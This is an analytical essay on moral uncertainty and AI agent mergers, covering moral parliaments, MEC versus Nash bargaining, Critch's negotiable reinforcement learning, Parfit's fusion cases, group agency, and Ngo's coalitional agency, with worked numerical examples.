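One motive for testing language models in these roles is a 2023 proposal to steer AI systems with an automated moral parliament. The simplest method is to have models score the options and average the scores. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three models on examples about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the theories equal credence because a survey had found that philosophers supported them roughly equally, and combined the models' scores using MEC with equal variance.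 On a test of commonsense moral judgements, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, while the separate models were right 71.5% to 77.1% of the time.

That gain may have little to do with moral uncertainty. Averaging several imperfect models usually cancels some of their errors, even if they were all trained on the same theory, and the experiment did not test a group of models trained that way. It also did not include moral dilemmas, where the theories would disagree most. Three doctoral students in philosophy also judged the system. Its choices matched their own judgements in 14 of 16 cases, while those of Delphi, a model trained directly on commonsense morality, matched in 13. All three students thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

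Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a language model to train another agent. In one scenario, the agent has to fetch milk quickly from a room full of crying babies. The language model judges the possible actions from five ethical perspectives, and the experimenters write the credences into its prompt. A formula for combining conflicting evidence turns the judgements into a reward for the agent. They report that this gave more consistent results than other ways of combining the judgements. Formulas of this kind usually give less weight to a source that disagrees with the rest, which is sensible for a faulty sensor but could suppress a minority moral view that is right. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) similarly combines the moral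 scores of several language models, but it weights them by each model's estimated reliability as a judge, not by how likely a moral theory is to be true.

None of these systems involves negotiation, which would require models that can represent a theory faithfully. A prompt can assign a model a role, such as the strict Kantian in *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions of equal authority. Models can also be trained, and *MoralReason* (2025) uses 680 ambiguous scenarios to teach them to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based reasoning to new cases.

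Models may not stick to their assigned views once they start deliberating. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports 120 deliberations about two policy questions, using a system called the AI Council. It says that agents in such systems tend to converge on the same option, whatever values they are supposed to represent. In a child welfare case, using a different small model for each set of values reduced the concentration of first choices from 70.9% to 46.1%, so some of the earlier agreement probably came from the shared model. The remaining disagreement might reflect the assigned values or just differences between the models.

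Discussion can also change the result without any bargaining. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six language models, both alone and in groups of identical agents. After six rounds of discussion, the groups were more willing than the same model alone to accept harm for a greater benefit. An average of the agents' separate judgements would not have shown this shift. But the agents did not represent different theories and were assigned no credences, so the shift was not a compromise. These trials give no evidence that negotiation between models representing different theories reaches better decisions than a credence-weighted average of their scores.

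### What people regard as the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) used human judges to compare a sum with a product directly. They asked adults in the United States to choose between health proposals affecting three equally large groups. Depending on the version, the proposals reduced costs, shortened travel or waiting times, or lengthened lives. One example gave the savings in dollars per medical visit.

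| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the gains favours proposal two, while multiplying them, as the Nash rule does, favours proposal three. Moore and colleagues call the first approach utilitarian and the second contractualist, because the second aims at something all the groups could agree to.

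The main experiment used 18 sets of figures on which the two methods disagreed. Each of its four conditions had 102 participants, and three of the conditions included charts to make the figures easier to compare. With charts, participants chose the product's answer in 67% to 76% of their responses and the sum's answer in 11% to 18%. Without charts, they chose the product's answer in 54% and the sum's in 17%. Random guessing would have selected each answer 33% of the time.

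The result without charts deserves less weight. When both methods favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, so many of them may have struggled with the numbers. The result with charts is stronger, especially because the product remained popular when participants saw only a chart designed to illustrate the sum.

Still, people may simply have been avoiding inequality rather than multiplying gains. Moore and colleagues tested this by comparing the product of the gains with their sum minus a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's answer whenever the two methods gave different answers. But at two of the penalties tested, the answers were always the same, so the experiment can't distinguish the Nash rule from every rule that penalises inequality.

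The two methods usually agree. When each gain could be only 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible cases, or 0.8%. When gains were drawn at random from between 1 and 101, they disagreed in 17% of cases. In data from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people about dilemmas for self-driving cars, the methods disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases.

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models. When the methods disagreed, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But on the simpler set of figures, when the methods agreed, it did better than chance only if its prompt described how to calculate the product. Smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would choose.

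The human results do support the product as a fair compromise between groups of people. Under proposal two, the third of the people affected who save only $1 could reasonably complain, since everyone else saves $101. This matters for a public robot like the firefighter, whose "credences" are the shares of people who support each theory.

The donor's problem is different. Suppose the three columns are scores, in a shared unit, from theories she finds equally plausible. Under MEC, proposal two has an expected score of about 67.7 and proposal three has 51. Choosing proposal two carries a one-in-three risk of doing almost no good, but it doesn't leave a third of the people with almost nothing. She may want to avoid that risk, but the participants were judging fairness, not how cautious someone should be about her own moral doubt. The survey also measured every group's gains in the same unit,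 so it didn't test how well the Nash rule works without a common scale.

Moore and colleagues suggest extending their methods to one person's conflicting values, and note that the same mathematics would apply but its assumptions may not hold. A closer test would present the same figures as the scores of three theories in one person's mind. If participants still chose proposal three, that would show only that they share the caution built into the Nash rule. It would not answer Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objections to that caution.

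## Is a merged agent one agent with a fixed moral parliament?

A morally unsure donor and a successor built by two founders can do the same sums over the five grants. This suggests a simple description of a merger, on which the merged agent is one agent with a moral parliament that never changes. Whether the description fits depends on what stays fixed. There are at least three possibilities:

- Constant weights: each value system has the same weight in every decision, on a scale that never changes.
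- A constant rule: the value systems bargain again over each decision, always by the same procedure.
- Resident delegates: some part of the agent goes on representing each value system and takes part in its decisions.

A successor that maximises a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, has constant weights and doesn't bargain again over each decision, which can make a large difference. Suppose founder 1 has value system 1, founder 2 has value system 2, and they are choosing between two designs. One gives each of them a permanent weight of 0.5. The other applies the Nash rule to each decision separately, with equal exponents and a disagreement point of 0 for both. In the first year, either design funds the vaccine. In the second year, ten times as much is at stake for founder 1, so the clinic scores 100 for founder 1 and the vaccine 50, while founder 2's scores stay the same.

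The design with constant weights now funds the clinic, which scores a total of 50 to the vaccine's 28.5. The bargaining design still funds the vaccine, because multiplying one side's scores by ten doesn't change which option the Nash rule selects.

| Design | Year 1 | Year 2 | Founder 1's total | Founder 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | Vaccine | Clinic | 105 | 7 |
| Bargaining each year | Vaccine | Vaccine | 55 | 14 |

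Founder 2 would prefer the bargaining design. But both founders could do better than that design by funding cage reform in the first year and then holding a lottery with a 20% chance of the clinic and an 80% chance of the vaccine, which would give them expected totals of 60 and 15.6. Bargaining over one year at a time is wasteful here for the same reason it was for Jenny. By contrast, no plan is better for both founders than the one that constant weights produce.

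Neither design needs resident delegates. The bargaining design has to store the two utility functions separately so that it can multiply the founders' gains. The design with constant weights could add the functions together once and delete the originals.

### What choices reveal

An observer who saw only a merged agent's choices could not work out which goals its founders had combined. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor's totals for the grants are 6, 5.8, 4, 3.6 and 3.6. A merger between two quite different founders, each with a weight of 0.5, would produce the same totals:

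| Grant | Another founder | Its partner | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Vaccine | 10 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Cage reform | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Each lesser campaign | 0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The two successors would make the same choice from any list of these grants and lotteries over them. So would an agent built from scratch with those totals as its only goal, and a person certain of a single moral theory that scored the grants this way.

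An observer who knew the founders' utility functions could recover the weights. For example, the successor is indifferent between the vaccine and a lottery with a 90% chance of the clinic and a 10% chance of cage reform. If w is founder 1's weight, the vaccine scores 7 − 2w and the lottery scores 1 + 8w, which are equal only when w is 0.6.

An agent that keeps bargaining by Nash's rule is easier to identify. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, it prefers a lottery with a 20% chance of the clinic and an 80% chance of the vaccine to either grant for certain, and would give up as much as 2% of each founder's gain to have the lottery. An agent that maximises expected utility would never do that, so an observer could offer the agent the clinic, the vaccine and the lottery, and see whether it accepts smaller gains to have the lottery.

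An agent that pays in this test has violated independence, if the grants are all it cares about, but it may have no founders, because somebody could have designed a single agent that prefers mixtures. An agent that doesn't pay may still be bargaining, since the Nash rule with equal exponents funds the vaccine for certain in the first year of the example above. The observer could then raise the stakes for one founder and see whether the agent's choice changes, but would need to know what the founders wanted.

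### Whether a moral argument is worth hearing

The donor's choices also look like those of a merged agent as long as her credences stay the same. The difference appears when someone gives her a new moral argument.

Suppose she can read a book about whether animals' interests matter morally. She expects it either to raise her credence in value system 1 from 0.6 to 0.8 or to lower it to 0.4, with equal probability. If she takes her numbers at face value and doesn't read the book, she funds the clinic, with an expected score of 6. If the book raises her credence to 0.8, she still funds the clinic, with an expected score of 8. If it lowers her credence to 0.4, she funds the vaccine, with an expected score of 6.2. The average of 8 and 6.2 is 7.1, so reading the book is worth 1.1 points to her.

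The calculation makes sense because her credences are estimates of which theory is true, so if the book changes them for good reasons, she is more likely to act on the true theory. The weights in a merger are the terms of a deal, and no moral argument can show that they are mistaken. A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would fund the clinic whatever was in the book, so it would give up nothing to read it. It would even have a reason to avoid the book if reading it might change its weights. With the weights reversed, the successor would fund the vaccine, which is 0.2 points worse than the clinic by its present weights.

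But a founder can be unsure about morality. Suppose founder 1 is now a charity that is evenly divided between value systems 1 and 2 and has weight 0.6 in the merger. Founder 2 has the other 0.4 and wants what value system 2 recommends. If the successor copies the charity's present credences, value system 1 has weight 0.3 and value system 2 has 0.7, so the successor funds cage reform. Cage reform scores 5 by the charity's own estimate.

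The founders could instead program the successor to follow the charity's moral beliefs as they develop. Suppose the successor is sure to learn which value system is right before it makes the grant. It will then fund the clinic if value system 1 is right and cage reform if value system 2 is right, so the charity's expected score is 10. Founder 2's expected score falls from 10 to 5, so it would want something in return. The weights between the founders stay fixed under this agreement, but the charity's share works like a moral parliament whose seats can be reallocated. Moral evidence is therefore valuable to a merged agent only if at least one founder cared about the moral truth and the design preserves that concern.

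### Founders who disagree about the facts

Constant weights are efficient only if the founders have the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows why with the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

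If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose they agree instead that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximises a sum with constant weights can't carry out this agreement. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If her weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is below 1/3, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could break ties by colour, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

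Critch proves that an efficient agent must multiply each party's weight by the probability which that party gave to what the agent has observed. After an observation o, it maximises:

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂ | o]

Here w₁ is party 1's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability party 1 gave to the observation, and E₁[u₁ | o] is party 1's expected utility after the observation, according to its own beliefs. The formula covers any number of observations and takes the agent's earlier actions as given.

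The proof is similar to the argument for weighted sums. If the parties can draw lots between plans, any efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own probabilities. A plan contains a separate instruction for each thing the robot might see. The instruction for a red cake matters only if the cake looks red, so its value to each party is multiplied by the probability that party gives to seeing red, which is 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. If they start with equal weights, the robot should choose that instruction as if Alice had a weight of 0.9. This is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

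The same rule can change which of the five grants a successor funds. Suppose the founders begin with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and have agreed to treat the table's units as a common scale. Before choosing, the successor learns the result of an election that doesn't affect the grants.

| | Founder 1 | Founder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability given to the actual result | 0.25 | 0.5 |
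| Product | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| New weight | about 0.43 | about 0.57 |

With its starting weights, the successor would have funded the clinic. It now funds the vaccine, whose total is about 6.14, compared with 5.71 for cage reform and 4.29 for the clinic. If the election had gone the other way, founder 1's weight would have risen to about 0.69 and the successor would have funded the clinic.

Both founders could reasonably accept this plan in advance. Founder 1 expected 8.75 points, based on a 75% chance of getting the clinic, and founder 2 expected 3.5. A lottery unrelated to the election that gave founder 1 the same 8.75 points would give founder 2 only 1.75.

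When the founders share their beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so each observation multiplies both weights by the same number and the ratio between them never changes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents Harsanyi's formula as this special case. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob thought Alice had seen the cake, he should change his prediction instead of betting against her.

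Critch points out that the arithmetic closely resembles learning from evidence. The donor could do the same sum. Suppose she thinks an argument has a 25% chance of surviving criticism if value system 1 is true and a 50% chance if value system 2 is true. If it survives, her credence in value system 1 should fall from 0.6 to about 0.43, and she should also fund the vaccine.

Critch therefore offers a second interpretation of the weights, as beliefs about a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which goals are correct. Someone whose priorities shifted this way might feel that they were finding the answer to a moral question. But Critch calls the hidden fact a fiction, because value system 2 gained influence in the election example when the founder who held it made a better political forecast, which gives the donor no reason to become more confident that animals matter. A merged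 agent's weights can therefore change in a way that looks like moral learning even though the agent has learned nothing about morality.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in software. The agent moved around a grid with two goals, each valued by one of two parties. Party 1 believed every move would succeed, while Party 2 believed the ground was slippery and each move had a 20% chance of failing.

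When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for party 2's goal. Each success multiplied party 2's weight, relative to party 1's, by 0.8. After eight successes this ratio had fallen to about 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards party 1's goal. In a slippery world, the first move failed. Party 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it. A founder that is certain of something false can thus lose all influence permanently in an efficient merger.

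### Leaving the agreement

These agreements are attractive before anyone knows who will win the bets, but the losers may want to leave afterwards. Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing party would expect at each step by running 100 simulations based on its beliefs. Party 2 expected the agent to reach its goal until the agent turned away, and then party 2's estimate dropped sharply. At that point, party 2 would have had good reason to take back its share of the agent if it could.

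A right to leave can destroy the benefits of a bet. Suppose Bob could claim half the cake whenever the robot was about to give all of it to Alice, and Alice could do the same to him. They would always end up with half each, and their expected scores would fall from 27 to 20. Critch and Russell say these contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them once the bets are settled.

In the kind of merger Dai described, the founders avoid this problem by handing over their resources and shutting down, so nobody is left to leave or renegotiate. Unlike moral theories, founders can refuse to merge, but they lose that protection once they agree, so they have to secure everything they want beforehand. Critch notes that efficiency alone doesn't protect them, because a machine that ignores one party completely is also efficient.

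*The Just Soul* (2014) describes a similar line that philosophers commonly draw between people and parts of people. On this view, two separate people have a duty to compromise with each other and not to use coercion, but a person's daytime and night-time selves may do either because they belong to the same person. For example, the daytime self may lock away the whisky. If a merged agent is likewise a single agent, its founders' goals may have no moral claim on it once the merger is complete, so the founders must build any protection they want for those goals into the design.

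A merger resembles a single bargain over everything the successor will do, so its terms apply even to situations the founders never considered. In the example with two designs, founder 2 got nothing in the second year because the stakes for founder 1 had risen tenfold. Founder 2 could have asked for a larger weight if the founders had foreseen this. Otherwise, it couldn't have renegotiated when the stakes changed, because it no longer existed after the merger.

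The founders could keep a way to renegotiate. Critch and Russell mention families that share domestic robots and companies that share a security system. Such owners usually go on existing and keep some control, a case Critch and Russell leave for future work. The founders could also build delegates into the successor, with the power to demand a review if circumstances changed enough. The successor would then have to negotiate, which is one of the things merging was meant to avoid.

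### Fused people and group agents

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagines two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. One person wakes up and seems to remember both lives. The new person can keep all the desires that are compatible. If one of the original people liked the architect Palladio and intended to visit Venice, and the other liked the painter Giotto and intended to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and both plans. Other desires conflict. If one hated red hair and always voted Labour, while the other loved red hair and always voted Conservative, and these feelings were equally strong, the new person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. If one feeling was stronger, the new person keeps a weaker form of it.

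A weighted sum treats conflicting goals in much the same way. If one founder gives red hair a score of +3, the other gives it −1, and their weights are equal, the successor gives it +1. Parfit's floating voter, formed by fusing a Labour supporter with a Conservative, cares less than either did about which party wins. Fusion of this kind fits constant weights well, but it leaves no separate delegates inside the new person to represent the original views.

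Parfit thinks fusion is neither clearly death nor clearly survival, because survival can be a matter of degree. He points out that people often welcome treatments that change their character and desires, and that someone could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as a husband or wife. The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that fusion is hard even to imagine. Parfit (1987) accepted some of Gillett's criticisms of bizarre examples, but replied that he used such examples to examine people's beliefs about themselves, not the meaning of their concepts. Fusion is easier to describe for two AIs with explicit utility functions, and they may not care whether they survive. An AI that wants only paperclips will accept a merger if it leads to more paperclips, whether or not the merger counts as its death.

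Organisations are a more familiar case of one agent made from several. List (2021) compares AI systems with organisations such as corporations, courts and states, because both can pursue goals as agents in their own right. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, explains how a group's views can differ from its members' views. In his example, three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

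| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the three reasons, yet everyone rejects the conclusion. The company can be consistent only if it overrules its members on at least one question. Pettit argues that groups with lasting purposes have to impose consistency on their collective judgments, and that a group that does this is a subject with a mind of its own.

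A successor that maximises a weighted sum doesn't face this dilemma, because it adds up strengths of preference instead of counting votes, and its founders share beliefs about matters such as how well the protection works. A successor whose resident delegates voted on one question at a time could face it, and would sometimes have to overrule all of them to act as one agent.

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, rejects List and Pettit's view that the members of a group agent remain agents themselves. Rovane argues that when people reason together from the group's point of view, some of their thoughts and actions belong to the group, and each person's own point of view then covers less than a whole human life. Rovane concludes that no agent exists simply by nature, because unity always takes effort. Both a group and a part of a person can achieve that unity.

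This disagreement matters for a family that shares a robot, but not for founders that shut down after the merger. Rovane's account suggests a demanding test for resident delegates, that each should be able to reason from its own point of view. The terms of a weighted sum don't reason, and Newberry and Ord's delegates do so only in the imagination of the person who convenes the parliament.

### Agents as coalitions

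Some researchers think that every agent is a kind of coalition. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes. These probabilities stand for both what the agent expects and what it tends to bring about. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. To combine several agents, Lee and colleagues take a weighted geometric average of the agents' probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 1. They then ask whether every agent expects more utility from the combined probabilities than from its own.

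The following numbers show that this is possible with three outcomes and equal weights.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Geometric average, rescaled | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 93.75% | 90% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 3.125% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 9% | 3.125% | 5% |
| Each agent's expected utility | −0.358 on its own | −0.358 on its own | −0.318 | −0.445 |

The geometric average makes A more likely, which benefits both agents, because it penalises any outcome that one of them considers improbable. The ordinary average leaves both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that it can never benefit one agent without harming another, and note that using it amounts to letting a randomly chosen agent decide. They also prove that no combination can benefit both agents if there are only two outcomes and the agents' probabilities differ, because the combined probability always lies between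 the two original ones and so moves in the wrong direction for at least one agent.

The model shows how a combined agent could be good for all its parts, but this is weak evidence that a real merged agent contains those parts. Two identical agents with the probabilities in the fourth column would produce the same combination, so we can't infer the members from the combination. The gains also depend on assuming that an agent acts by sampling from its probabilities. If either agent could choose an outcome directly, it would choose A, get a utility of about −0.105, and gain nothing by combining with the other.

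Richard Ngo, one of the three authors, has a broader proposal called coalitional agency, in which an agent's goals are themselves smaller agents that compete and bargain with each other. Ngo thinks a merger based on a weighted sum is too rigid for founders that can't foresee every decision. He thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure that gives each of them a lasting role and makes honesty worthwhile. For example, when two people divide a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. The members could also vote, or each could have its own area of responsibility. Such a merged agent would have a fixed rule and resident delegates, but its weights might change.

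It is unclear what would make the members keep their agreements without an outside authority. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier post that describes the idea as speculative, suggests that an agent that breaks its past commitments gives its future self less reason to keep the ones it makes now. Agents might therefore settle on staying loyal to their earlier selves. This gives an agent some reason to keep its word, but perhaps not enough when keeping a promise made in ignorance would require a very large sacrifice.

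One critic argued on a forum that two AIs would want an efficient merger, and that an efficient merger produces an agent that maximises a weighted sum, if necessary after a coin toss. Ngo replied by comparing the merger to a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for different decisions, some of their choices will fit together badly. Putting one spouse in charge, with instructions to consider both spouses' interests, would be more efficient, but the other would be unwise to agree. Countries accept some of the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

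Another critic thought the coalition was unnecessary, since a single agent could decide to act as a coalition of its goals would want. Ngo answered that one could also describe a company as a set of contracts between individuals, but that this would make its policies and the disputes over them harder to understand.

Ngo's reply about marriage is convincing for agents that must rely on each other's continued good behaviour. It is much less convincing for founders that can jointly build a successor and check its utility function before handing anything over, because neither then has to trust the other with power. Founders that are neural networks without explicit utility functions may be unable to build such a successor, and a coalition with resident delegates may be the closest they can get to a merger.
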